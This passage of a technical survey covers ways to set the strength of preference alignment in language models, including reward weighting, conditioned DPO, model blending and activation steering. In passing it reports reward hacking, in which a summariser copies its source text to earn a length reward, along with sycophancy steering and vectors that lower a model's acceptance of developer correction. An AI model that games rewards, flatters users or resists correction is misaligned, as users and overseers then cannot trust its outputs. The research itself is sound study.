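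The same thing follows from the closed form behind DPO, in which a weight $w$ on a reward $r$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(w\,r/\beta)$, so the result depends on what the starting model was likely to write. Suppose the starting model writes a wedding toast with a humour of 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, and answers a tax question with a humour of 0.1 in 95% of cases and 0.7 in 5%. The two possible answers differ by 0.6 in both cases, so a given weight shifts the odds by the same factor, say 4. The funnier toast then has a probability of 80%, which gives an average humour of 0.68, while the funnier tax answer has a probability of about 17%, which gives an average of 0.20.

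Varying the weights can also fail to produce any behaviour in the middle of a range. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated fisherman who divides his time between fishing and gathering wood, and who can expect 100 items in total however he divides it. If wood has a weight of 0.6 and fish 0.4, a 60–40 split earns 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, but gathering only wood earns 60. A weight of 0.6 therefore rewards gathering only wood more than gathering 60% wood. When the researchers trained agents on weights from 0.1 to 0.9, one objective tended to dominate, as expected.

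A target level taken from a reward model may not mean the same thing for every prompt, because the zero point of the model's scores can shift between prompts. *Rewards-in-Context* subtracts a single average for the whole dataset, which doesn't remove these shifts. Ratings against a fixed rubric are less prone to them.

### Controllable Preference Optimization

Guo and colleagues kept target levels but added a training stage that compares answers by how well they match the request. They trained Mistral-7B and specified the levels with preference tokens, short labels such as "Helpfulness: 5" placed with the question. The levels for helpfulness and honesty come from GPT-4's ratings.

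The supervised stage works much like SteerLM's. The team trained on 114,000 examples, about half of them ordinary conversations. The rest were labeled for one, two or three objectives, in balanced proportions, so that a user can set one objective and leave the others unset.

The DPO stage needs pairs of answers with a winner and a loser. Each instruction in the data has four answers from different models. The team attached a requested level $c_i$ for one or more objectives and gave each answer the score

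$$R = \sum_i \omega_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if objective } i \text{ is controlled,}\\ p_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's rating on objective $i$, $\omega_i$ the importance of that objective, and $\lambda_i$ the weight on matching the request. The answer with the higher $R$ wins the pair. The same two answers can therefore swap places when the label changes. With "Helpfulness: 5" the better answer wins, and with "Helpfulness: 1" the worse one does. The team trained on 120,000 such pairs with the usual DPO loss, keeping the label in the input.

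The table gives GPT-4's scores out of 10. MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, measures helpfulness, and HaluEval 2.0, a test for made-up facts, measures honesty.

| Requested level | Helpfulness, supervised stage only | Helpfulness, plain DPO added | Helpfulness, full method | Honesty, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 6.32 |
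| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.80 |

The supervised stage alone gave a range of about 2.2 points in helpfulness. Adding plain DPO, which always favours the better answer, cut the range to 0.4 points. The full method widened it to 5.6 points but spaced the levels unevenly. Helpfulness rose by 3.2 points between levels 2 and 3 and barely changed between 4 and 5, while honesty fell between 2 and 3. For harmlessness, the team tested only the two end levels, which scored 1.56 and 7.64.

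Nearly all of the added range in helpfulness is at the low end. A version of the model fine-tuned without labels scored 6.53, so the new model mainly learned to be less helpful on request. That has uses, but it is quite different from setting a tutor's warmth. The quality results are also hard to apply to style, because helpfulness and honesty are themselves forms of quality, and a low score at level 1 is what the user asked for.

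At level 5, the top of the scale, control caused no measurable loss in helpfulness. The full method scored 6.92, compared with 6.83 for plain DPO. But the model's overall average of 7.69 combines three settings, each tested on the benchmark for its own objective. Because the objectives partly conflict, the model scored only 4.09 on MT-Bench with harmlessness alone set to 5, compared with 7.11 with helpfulness set to 5.

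Guo and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. As it rose, control kept improving, while answer quality improved at first and then fell. They conclude that too much control can harm the model's ability to generate text. The formula suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a user asks for helpfulness 3 and leaves honesty free. Answer A is rated 5 for both, and answer B is rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty. If the two objectives are equally important, A scores $5 - 2\lambda$ and B scores 4. B scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, so the model learns to give up some honesty to match the requested helpfulness more closely. The team found the best compromise at $\lambda = 0.4$, where A would still score higher despite missing the requested helpfulness by two levels.

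### One model for many trade-offs

Weights remain popular because a few numbers can describe a compromise between objectives, and a single model can learn to follow many sets of them. *Conditioned Language Policy* trains such a model with reward-based fine-tuning, which avoids training and storing a separate model for each compromise. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues judge that existing methods either take a lot of compute to train or don't steer strongly enough, and propose a version of DPO that takes variable weights.

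In 2025, Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, trained on randomly drawn weights. At each training step the method draws a list of weights $w$, gives it to the model as an extra input, and minimises the DPO losses for the separate objectives, added up with those weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_j w_j\, L_j\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, w)\big)\Big].$$

Language models take the weights as input through a mask on trained vectors placed before the prompt, so their architecture stays the same.

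After training, COS-DPO also lets the user change $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model, here called the temperature. Ren and colleagues prove that if a model is optimal for one temperature, then an optimal model for a temperature $c$ times as high follows from simple arithmetic on the scores:

$$s_{c\beta} = s_0 + \tfrac{1}{c}\,(s_\beta - s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting model's score for an answer and $s_\beta$ the trained model's. Doubling the temperature puts the result halfway between the two models, and halving it goes as far again beyond the trained model. For log probabilities, this has the same form as the slider that Zhang, Liu and colleagues built from a phrase in a prompt, with $1/c$ in place of their $\lambda$. It gives the user a dial for overall strength, although not one marked in levels.

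Changing all the temperatures by the same factor requires no further training. Another version also takes the temperatures as inputs, so they can be set separately for each objective. Ren and colleagues call their tests of this version preliminary, and ran them on a task that involves ranking items rather than writing text.

*One Model for All* makes the same numbers serve as weights and as targets. He and colleagues place a list of weights $\mathbf{p}$, which sum to 1, in front of the prompt and train the model to maximise

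$$c_1\, \mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{J} \;-\; c_2 \max\!\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}],\, \mathbf{p}) - \phi\big).$$

In the first term, $\mathbf{J}$ contains the usual reinforcement-learning objective for each reward, and $\mathbf{p}$ weights these objectives. In the second, $\mathbf{R}$ contains the rescaled rewards, and a penalty applies if their averages are further from $\mathbf{p}$ than the tolerance $\phi$ allows (MSE is the mean squared error). At each training step, the method chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$ so that the update improves both terms where possible. An approximation keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary RLHF, and a single graphics card was enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

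The method rescales the reward by subtracting its running average, dividing by two standard deviations and adding 1. A weight of 1 then targets the average reward, 0.5 one standard deviation below it, and 0 two standard deviations below. These targets apply to the average over many prompts, so the penalty doesn't prevent responses from scoring high on one prompt and low on another. Since the weights must sum to 1, a user can't ask for 0.8 on both of two objectives.

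He and colleagues trained Llama models on eleven pairs of weights to trade off humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness. They measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the balance between the two rewards always follows the requested order. Their models scored 1.00 on both trade-offs. *Rewards-in-Context* scored 0.78 and 0.91, and Rewarded Soups, which blends separately trained models, scored 1.00 and 0.96. Tau measures only order, so a model can score 1.00 even if the range of balances it produces is compressed. He and colleagues' models also followed weights they hadn't seen in training, with no obvious loss of performance.

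The team measured quality by hypervolume, the area of the reward space covered by a method's results at all its settings. It grows when the rewards are higher or more spread out. On humour and helpfulness, the new model scored 14.2, compared with 6.7 for *Rewards-in-Context*. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the scores were much closer, at 10.2 and 9.3. By this measure, the model with better control also gave better answers. But the team used reward models both to train the model and to grade it, and a model can raise such scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. The main comparison also doesn't test whether the model still gets facts or calculations right.

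### A control channel built in from the start

All the methods so far add control to a model that has already learned to write without it. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate control input from the start of pretraining.

The control signals come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic or style. The team took 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B, discarded the unclear ones, and grouped similar ones, which left 844 units with plain-language descriptions. They cut the pretraining text into segments of about 256 tokens and labelled each segment with some of the units it contained and some it lacked.

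During pretraining, an encoder reads these labels and a decoder writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every layer but sends nothing back, so the text can't directly overwrite the control signal. The model also learns to predict the next segment's labels, and it uses these predictions when nobody is steering it.

As in the rainy Sunday example, the earlier part of a document often makes what comes next easy to predict, and when it does, the labels add little. The team therefore cut the text at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations among documents. At those points the preceding text is little help in predicting what follows, so the model has to rely on the labels.

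To steer the finished model towards a concept, the user supplies either example texts or a one-sentence description, which the system converts into values for the 844 units. A strength factor from 0 to 6 scales these values. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the answers to ten instructions for each of 100 concepts, scoring presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following from 0 to 2. The table gives the results for steering from examples. Quality is the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following.

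| Strength factor | Concept score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

Settings in the bottom third of the range have almost no effect, and most of the change comes between 4 and 6. A calibration curve could correct for that. Quality fell by about a tenth over the whole range. At the highest setting, instruction-following was still 1.79, but fluency was only 0.97. Human readers would probably rate fluency higher, since they gave a 2 to 73 of the 126 sample answers that the judge had given a 1 for fluency.

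A simpler method did better on both measures. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model of similar size, on the same kind of steered conversations, with an instruction in the prompt describing the concept. It scored 1.61 for the concept and 1.35 for quality. They say the comparison favours this model because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test. Their main argument for a separate channel is security against hostile prompts. The fine-tuned model has no strength setting. When they gave Pythia a list of units with levels from 0 to 10, in the style of SteerLM, it scored 1.13 and 1.34.

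Preparing the training data also gave the team an unplanned measure of accuracy. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite its answers around a concept and told it never to change an answer where only one was correct. The same model then compared the two versions and found that 14.6% of the steered replies with a checkable answer contradicted the unsteered version. The team discarded these replies. There is no figure for how often two unsteered replies contradict each other, so some of the contradictions may be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same question.

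On standard benchmarks, Mancelle-3B did slightly worse than the Pythia model fine-tuned without steering data. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6%, and 14.0% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 15.2%. It scored one point higher on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Castillo and colleagues attribute the losses to repeating their pretraining text nearly ten times. Because the two models were trained on different text, this comparison can't show whether the control channel caused the gap. The scores also don't show how accuracy changes as the strength factor rises.

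## How can the strength be set after training by blending two models?

A developer who has aligned a model usually still has the version from before alignment. Mixing the two lets the developer set the strength of the preference without training a model to follow requested strengths. The developer can mix either the models' predictions or their weights. The theory is simpler for predictions, but a model with mixed weights takes less compute to run.

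### Why a mixture acts as a strength dial

The penalty β in RLHF, introduced earlier, determines how far alignment moves the model. The model barely changes if β is too large, but may learn to exploit flaws in the reward, which is called reward hacking, if β is too small. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) demonstrate reward hacking with a toy example, rewarding a small summarising model only for writing 40 to 50 tokens. As they weakened the penalty, the model earned more reward but its summaries got worse, because it could earn the reward just by copying the source text and stopping at the right length.

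Developers usually look for a good β by training a separate model for each candidate value. Liu and colleagues proved that, in theory, one aligned model is enough. Their proof starts from the closed form behind DPO:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp(r/\beta).$$

Raise it to the power $\lambda$, raise the starting model to the power $1-\lambda$, and multiply:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\lambda}\,\exp(\lambda r/\beta) \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/\lambda}\right).$$

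The blended model is the one that training with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the starting model and 1 gives the aligned model, while 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the penalty and 2 to halving it. COS-DPO's rule for changing the temperature, described in the previous section, is the same rule with $1/c$ in place of $\lambda$.

Suppose a model has two possible replies to a student's essay, a cool one and a warm one. Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 before alignment, and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the cool reply has a weight of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.35$ and the warm one $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.57$, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.62. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the same calculation gives about 0.09 and 0.91.

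Alignment multiplied the odds of the warm reply by 6 in this example, and a setting of $\lambda$ multiplies them by $6^\lambda$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, the probability of the warm reply is 40%, 62%, 80%, 91% and 96%, so each step adds less than the one before. $\lambda$ sets how much of the training's effect to apply, so a developer who wants a particular degree of warmth still has to measure a calibration curve. $\lambda$ also scales everything else the alignment training taught, so adjusting only warmth requires an aligned model trained only for warmth.

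### Blending one token at a time

The exact blend requires a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Liu and colleagues instead blend the two models' predictions for each next token, using the same formula as the phrase slider described earlier. The aligned model replaces the model with the phrase in its prompt, and the starting model replaces the one without it. Blending token by token is an approximation because it doesn't account for what is likely to follow each token. Suppose both models start half their emails with "Dear" and half with "Hi". After "Dear", their predictions are identical. After "Hi", there are two possible continuations, and the starting model picks the first 90% of the time while the aligned model picks the second 90% of the time. Blending token by token at $\lambda = 0.5$ leaves the openings at 50% each. The exact blend would start with "Dear" 62.5%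 of the time, since it favours answers to which both models give high probability.

The approximation works fairly well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained T5-Large, a model with under a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, and compared blends at $\lambda$ settings from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the matching penalties. With Google's PaLM 2 as judge, the blended and retrained models had similar win rates, even above $\lambda = 1$. But the gap between them widened as $\lambda$ increased on a second measure, how often a model assigned a higher probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected.

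High settings can also degrade the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr-7B gave instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and advised strongly against it at $\lambda = 1$. At 10 it still objected, but its words started to run together. In another test, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding any. It invented arguments at a setting near 0 and stuck to the list at 2. At 5 it copied the list word for word, with stray characters in between.

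The clearest evidence on accuracy is Zephyr's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which fell from 36.5% before alignment to 12.7% afterwards. Blends at about $\lambda = 0.5$ had scored almost as well in conversation as the fully aligned model, so Liu and colleagues retrained Zephyr at half the strength by doubling the penalty. The retrained model scored 30.0% on GSM8K, recovering nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy, while its MT-Bench score for conversation was 7.23, only slightly below the fully aligned model's 7.37. All three models scored between 61% and 62% on MMLU.

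Blending predictions requires running two models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed. Liu and colleagues suggest using blends to find a good strength and then retraining at that value, though the strength can then no longer be adjusted after training.

### Two paths through one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, put both versions into a single model. They copy the model's first layer, insert the copy in front of the original layers, and set some of its weights to zero so that at first it passes its input through unchanged. They then freeze the rest of the model and train only the new layer with DPO. At run time the text takes two paths, one through the new layer and one that skips it, and the system uses $\lambda$ to blend the two predictions for each token. This method trains about 2% of the parameters for Llama-3.1-8B,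 but the model still has to process both paths and store intermediate results for each.

The table shows results for two models. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which Qwen2.5-72B judged each model's answer better than a reference model's.

| λ | Arena-Hard win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard win rate, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench second turn, Qwen2.5-7B |
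|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 8.3% | 57.01% | 82.22% | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 60.05% | 77.75% | 7.53 |
| 1 | 24.4% | 45.1% | 60.65% | 72.71% | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 29.8% | 50.8% | 57.92% | 68.99% | 5.94 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 50.3% | 54.74% | 65.50% | 5.58 |

The win rate rises smoothly with $\lambda$, but by less at higher settings, as in the example of the two replies. The effect on accuracy depends on the model. On GSM8K, Qwen lost nearly 17 points as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 2, including 3.5 points in the last step, which didn't raise its win rate. Llama improved by 3.6 points up to $\lambda = 1$ and then fell below its starting score. On MMLU, Qwen lost only 2 points and Llama lost none.

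Qwen also got worse at follow-up questions. In one conversation, it solved a puzzle about who drives which car, and the user then asked it to list the car colours from last to first. The model ignored the puzzle and listed colours by general popularity. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. An extra round of training on longer conversations before alignment made the decline much smaller.

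Confining the training to one layer probably contributed to the problem too, since the data can't be the whole explanation. In a later paper, the team aligned the same Qwen model on the same data by training all its weights, and blended its predictions with the starting model's at $\lambda = 2$. This blend scored 8.28 on the second turn, compared with 5.58 for the version with an added layer.

Because $\lambda$ is adjustable, another fix is to lower it after the first turn. With $\lambda$ at 2 for the first question and 0.3 for the follow-up, Qwen scored 7.71 on the second turn, compared with 5.58 with $\lambda$ at 2 for both.

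### Choosing a blend during training

The later paper, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), has one method for use during training and another for use afterwards. The training-time method avoids running two models by teaching one model to imitate a blend. The developer picks a $\lambda$ and trains the starting model to minimise its KL divergence from the blended predictions. Each $\lambda$ produces a separate model, so this is a setting for developers rather than users.

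The team applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its aligned counterpart was DeepScaleR, a version other researchers had trained on maths problems, which reasons more briefly. Training towards a blend took only 200 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three maths tests and the average reduction in answer length.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Cut in tokens |
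|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.86% |
| λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.42% |
| λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.48% |
| λ = 5 | 31.25 | 27.50 | 83.95 | 47.83% |
| λ = 2, procedure repeated once | 29.17 | 25.00 | 81.35 | 54.63% |
| λ = 2, procedure repeated twice | 14.58 | 15.42 | 75.93 | 60.48% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the 54.63% cut as having no performance loss. That is fair relative to the starting model, since accuracy rose on two tests and fell by less than a point on the third. But the same model scores 12 points lower on AIME 2024 than the one trained at $\lambda = 1.5$, which matched or beat DeepScaleR on all three tests. Going somewhat beyond $\lambda = 1$ raised accuracy and shortened the output, while going further saved more tokens but lowered accuracy.

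The inference-time version reuses the added layer, which the team trained on short solutions so that $\lambda = 0$ gives the original slow reasoning and $\lambda = 1$ gives quick answers. Their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B show a sudden jump between the two, although they describe the transition as smooth. Between $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.75, the average answer on AIME 2024 shrank from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 42.9% to 11.3%. A user who wanted answers of about 3,000 tokens would have to look for a setting between those two values, and there may not be one. One likely reason for the jump is that the first few tokens largely determine whether the model reasons at length, so a small change in their probabilities can change the whole answer.

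Settings below zero push the model away from quick answers. At $\lambda = -0.25$, the same model was about 4 points more accurate than it was originally, on average across the three tests, and its answers were mostly longer.

### Blending weights instead of predictions

The cheapest option at run time is to mix the weights themselves. If $\theta_0$ stands for the starting model's weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that alignment made to them, the blended model has the weights

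$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\,\Delta\theta.$$

This is a single model of ordinary size, and making a new one takes seconds. But the proof for blended predictions doesn't carry over, because a model's predictions are not a linear function of its weights. For small changes they are approximately linear:

$$h(\theta_0 + \lambda\,\Delta\theta) \approx h(\theta_0) + \lambda\, J\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $h$ is the set of raw scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities, and $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each weight. As long as this holds, scaling the weight change scales the change in the scores by the same factor, and blending weights does the same thing as blending predictions. The approximation gets worse as $\lambda\,\Delta\theta$ gets larger. When Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of blending on Zephyr, mixing weights worked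 but gave lower MT-Bench scores.

Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, trains one model for each reward and averages their weights, with shares that add up to 1. With two rewards, raising one share lowers the other, so the shares control the balance between the rewards but can't set the strength of each independently. In the tests by He and colleagues described earlier, that balance followed the requested order almost perfectly.

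Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, used a single change to a model's weights, which they call an alignment vector, to set how expert its answers are. They trained Mistral-7B to prefer expert answers to generic ones, and generic answers to polite refusals, in medicine, finance and law. They then varied $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1 and recorded, for each test question, whether the model gave the highest probability to an expert answer, a generic answer or a refusal.

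| λ (medical questions) | Expert | Generic | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| −0.7 | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| −1.2 | 3% | 13% | 84% |

Lowering $\lambda$ moves the model from expert answers to refusals, even though nobody trained it to refuse. Control is less precise in the middle of the scale. At $\lambda = -0.7$, the generic answer was the most probable one for only 44% of the questions, and the rest split about evenly between expert answers and refusals, so the average is in the right place but the spread is wide. The results were somewhat better for answers the model wrote at this setting, of which GPT-4 labeled 60% generic and 40% refusals.

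The settings don't transfer between subjects either. The generic level was at −0.7 for medicine and law but −0.4 for finance. The medical vector also affected answers on the other subjects, and at −1.2 the model preferred to refuse about three quarters of financial and legal questions. With a safety vector, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased the share of questions on which the model favoured the safe answer from 53% to 93%, but negative settings gave inconsistent results.

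### Subtracting an opposite model

Negative settings work better when the training includes the opposite preference. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train one model to prefer helpful answers and another, on the same data with the labels swapped, to prefer unhelpful ones. The difference between their weights is the preference vector:

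$$\phi = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}.$$

The method multiplies $\phi$ by a scaling coefficient and adds the result to the starting model, and does the same for harmlessness. On Llama-3.1-8B, reward-model scores for both qualities changed smoothly as the coefficients went from −1 to +1.

The coefficient here is not directly comparable to $\lambda$ for an alignment vector. A coefficient of 1 is a larger step than $\lambda = 1$ because $\phi$ combines two training runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two runs changed the weights in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.71, where −1 means exactly opposite. If the two changes were equally large, $\phi$ is about 1.85 times as long as either one, compared with twice as long if they were exactly opposite. The unhelpful and harmful models also contribute, since using only the two positive models lowered the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 1.45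 and the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 1.27.

Liang and colleagues also compared vectors from three training runs that differed only in their random seed. With DPO, the vectors for helpfulness were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999. With PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF, the average was 0.26. A developer who retrains a PPO vector should therefore expect to recalibrate it.

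Scores improved as both coefficients increased together to about 1.0, then declined at higher values. The same pattern appears when researchers edit activations. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell little, if at all, at moderate settings. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about accuracy in general. In Qwen2.5-7B, the added layer lowered the MMLU score by 2 points and the GSM8K score by 17, so a loss in reasoning can easily go unnoticed on a test of knowledge.

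### Training in the tangent space

If weight blending fails because predictions aren't linear in the weights, one remedy is to train the weight change as if they were. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) does this by replacing the model during DPO training with its linear approximation, the formula with $J$ above. (The set of all such approximations around the starting weights is called the tangent space.) The effect of the resulting $\Delta\theta$ should then grow in proportion to $\lambda$. Training takes about 3.5 hours per preference on one graphics card, compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO.

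Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B separately on helpfulness and verbosity, added the two weight changes in different proportions, and had a reward model score the answers to 100 prompts. In one test, the helpfulness coefficient stayed at 1 while the verbosity coefficient rose from 0 to 5. With ordinary DPO, helpfulness collapsed at some settings and jumped abruptly at others. With tangent-space training, the scores changed smoothly over the whole range, and answers were generally more helpful at the same verbosity. Ordinary DPO reached lower verbosity, but only with a large drop in helpfulness. The advantage of tangent-space training was greatest for coefficients above 1, where the linear approximation is least likely to be accurate. Since the model has only a billion parameters, it isn't clear how much of this advantage would remain in a larger one.

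## How do edits to a model's internal activations set the strength?

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, it keeps a list of numbers, about four thousand in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer uses the list and adds to its values. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list that the layers update is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

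Activation steering changes a model's internal activations partway through its computation, while it is writing, and leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can therefore turn the steering up, down or off between answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users of a chat service can't apply it.

### Adding a direction

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced what is now the standard method, usually called CAA. It starts from multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows a trait and one that shows its opposite. For sycophancy, the question might be whether a user's mediocre poem is any good, with "(A) It's wonderful" and "(B) It needs work" as the options. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter A and the other with B. The team runs the model on both copies, records the activations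 at the answer letter in one layer, and averages the differences over the whole set:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[a(p,c^+) - a(p,c^-)\big].$$

Here $p$ is a question, $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two answer letters, and $a$ gives the activations. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the question, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise. The result $v$ is the steering vector. While the model writes, the system adds a multiple of it to the activations of every new token in that layer:

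$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. When a user suggested eating only dessert, Llama-2-7B called this a great idea at $\alpha = 2$, and at $\alpha = -2$ it explained why it couldn't recommend the diet. Making a vector takes less than five minutes on one graphics card.

Panickssery and colleagues present the coefficient as a precise control over the degree of a behaviour, but their tests mostly show direction. In Llama-2-13B, coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 gave answers that accept correction by the developers an average probability of 45%, 57% and 83%, so the step up was about twice the step down. For sycophancy, the same coefficients gave 56%, 63% and 60%, so adding the vector slightly lowered the score. Large coefficients made written answers worse, and the team limited the range for that reason. (A brief check on MMLU found no significant loss.)

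### Why the coefficient has no unit

The effect of a coefficient of $\alpha = 2$ depends on how long the vector is compared with the activations. If the vector has a length of 10 and the activations in that layer have a typical length of 100, it changes them by 20%. If their typical length is 40, it changes them by 50%.

Researchers usually report $\alpha$ in raw units anyway, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out, although activations are larger in larger models. Activation size also varies with depth. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 as at layer 22, and attributed a collapse in coherence to this difference. Published settings are therefore hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 2 in the dessert example, while *Linear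 Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), which adds its vectors in all layers at once, reports gibberish above 0.4.

One can fix the size problem by measuring the edit relative to the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, so $\alpha = 0.1$ always means an edit one tenth as long as the activation itself. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the raw coefficient but reports this kind of relative strength beside it.

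You still can't tell from a relative coefficient how formal or warm the answer will be. A small edit roughly multiplies the odds of a warm reply, as a reward weight or a blending weight does, so the result depends on how warm the model would have been without the edit.

Once an edit is large, making it larger can weaken the trait it is meant to strengthen. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. A low and a high coefficient can therefore give the same trait score, with readable text only at the low one.

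### Persona Vectors

CAA needs a set of suitable multiple-choice questions. Persona Vectors, which Anthropic published in 2025, needs only a trait's name and a short description. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, applied the method to 36 writing styles in four steps:

1. A strong language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes instructions that call for the style, instructions to avoid it, and neutral questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
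2. The model that they want to steer answers the questions under both sets of instructions. Another model can't do this step, because the vector consists of the steered model's own activations.
3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the style. The team keeps answers above 50 from the first set and below 50 from the second.
4. The vector is the average activation over all tokens of the first group minus the average over the second.

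After that, the system no longer needs the instructions and just adds $\alpha v$. The judge scores coherence under a separate rubric. The original Persona Vectors paper found that the trait scores agreed well with human ratings, but it checked only evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so its rubrics are less certain for a trait like warmth.

To choose $\alpha$, Subbiah and colleagues tried coefficients from 1 to 5 in two layers, then refined the best one in steps of 0.1. They kept the setting with the highest trait score at an average coherence of at least 75. This is a sensible way to get as much of a style as possible while keeping the text coherent, but it provides little information about weaker levels of the style.

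### Pre-Control: steering by a predicted score

Adding a fixed vector changes the activations by the same amount whether the answer is cold or already warm enough. In Pre-Control, the method Zhang and colleagues built for their target objective, the size of the change depends on how far the answer seems to be from the requested level.

The method relies on a value function $V$, a small neural network that reads the activations in the last layer after each token and predicts what score the finished answer will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training this network is awkward because the reward model scores only finished answers. Writing many endings for every unfinished answer would be slow, so the team used temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction partly on the later predictions for the same answer. If $N$ predictions follow token $t$ and the final score is $r$, the training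 target is

$$G_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda^{n-1}\,V(h_{t+n}) + \lambda^{N} r,$$

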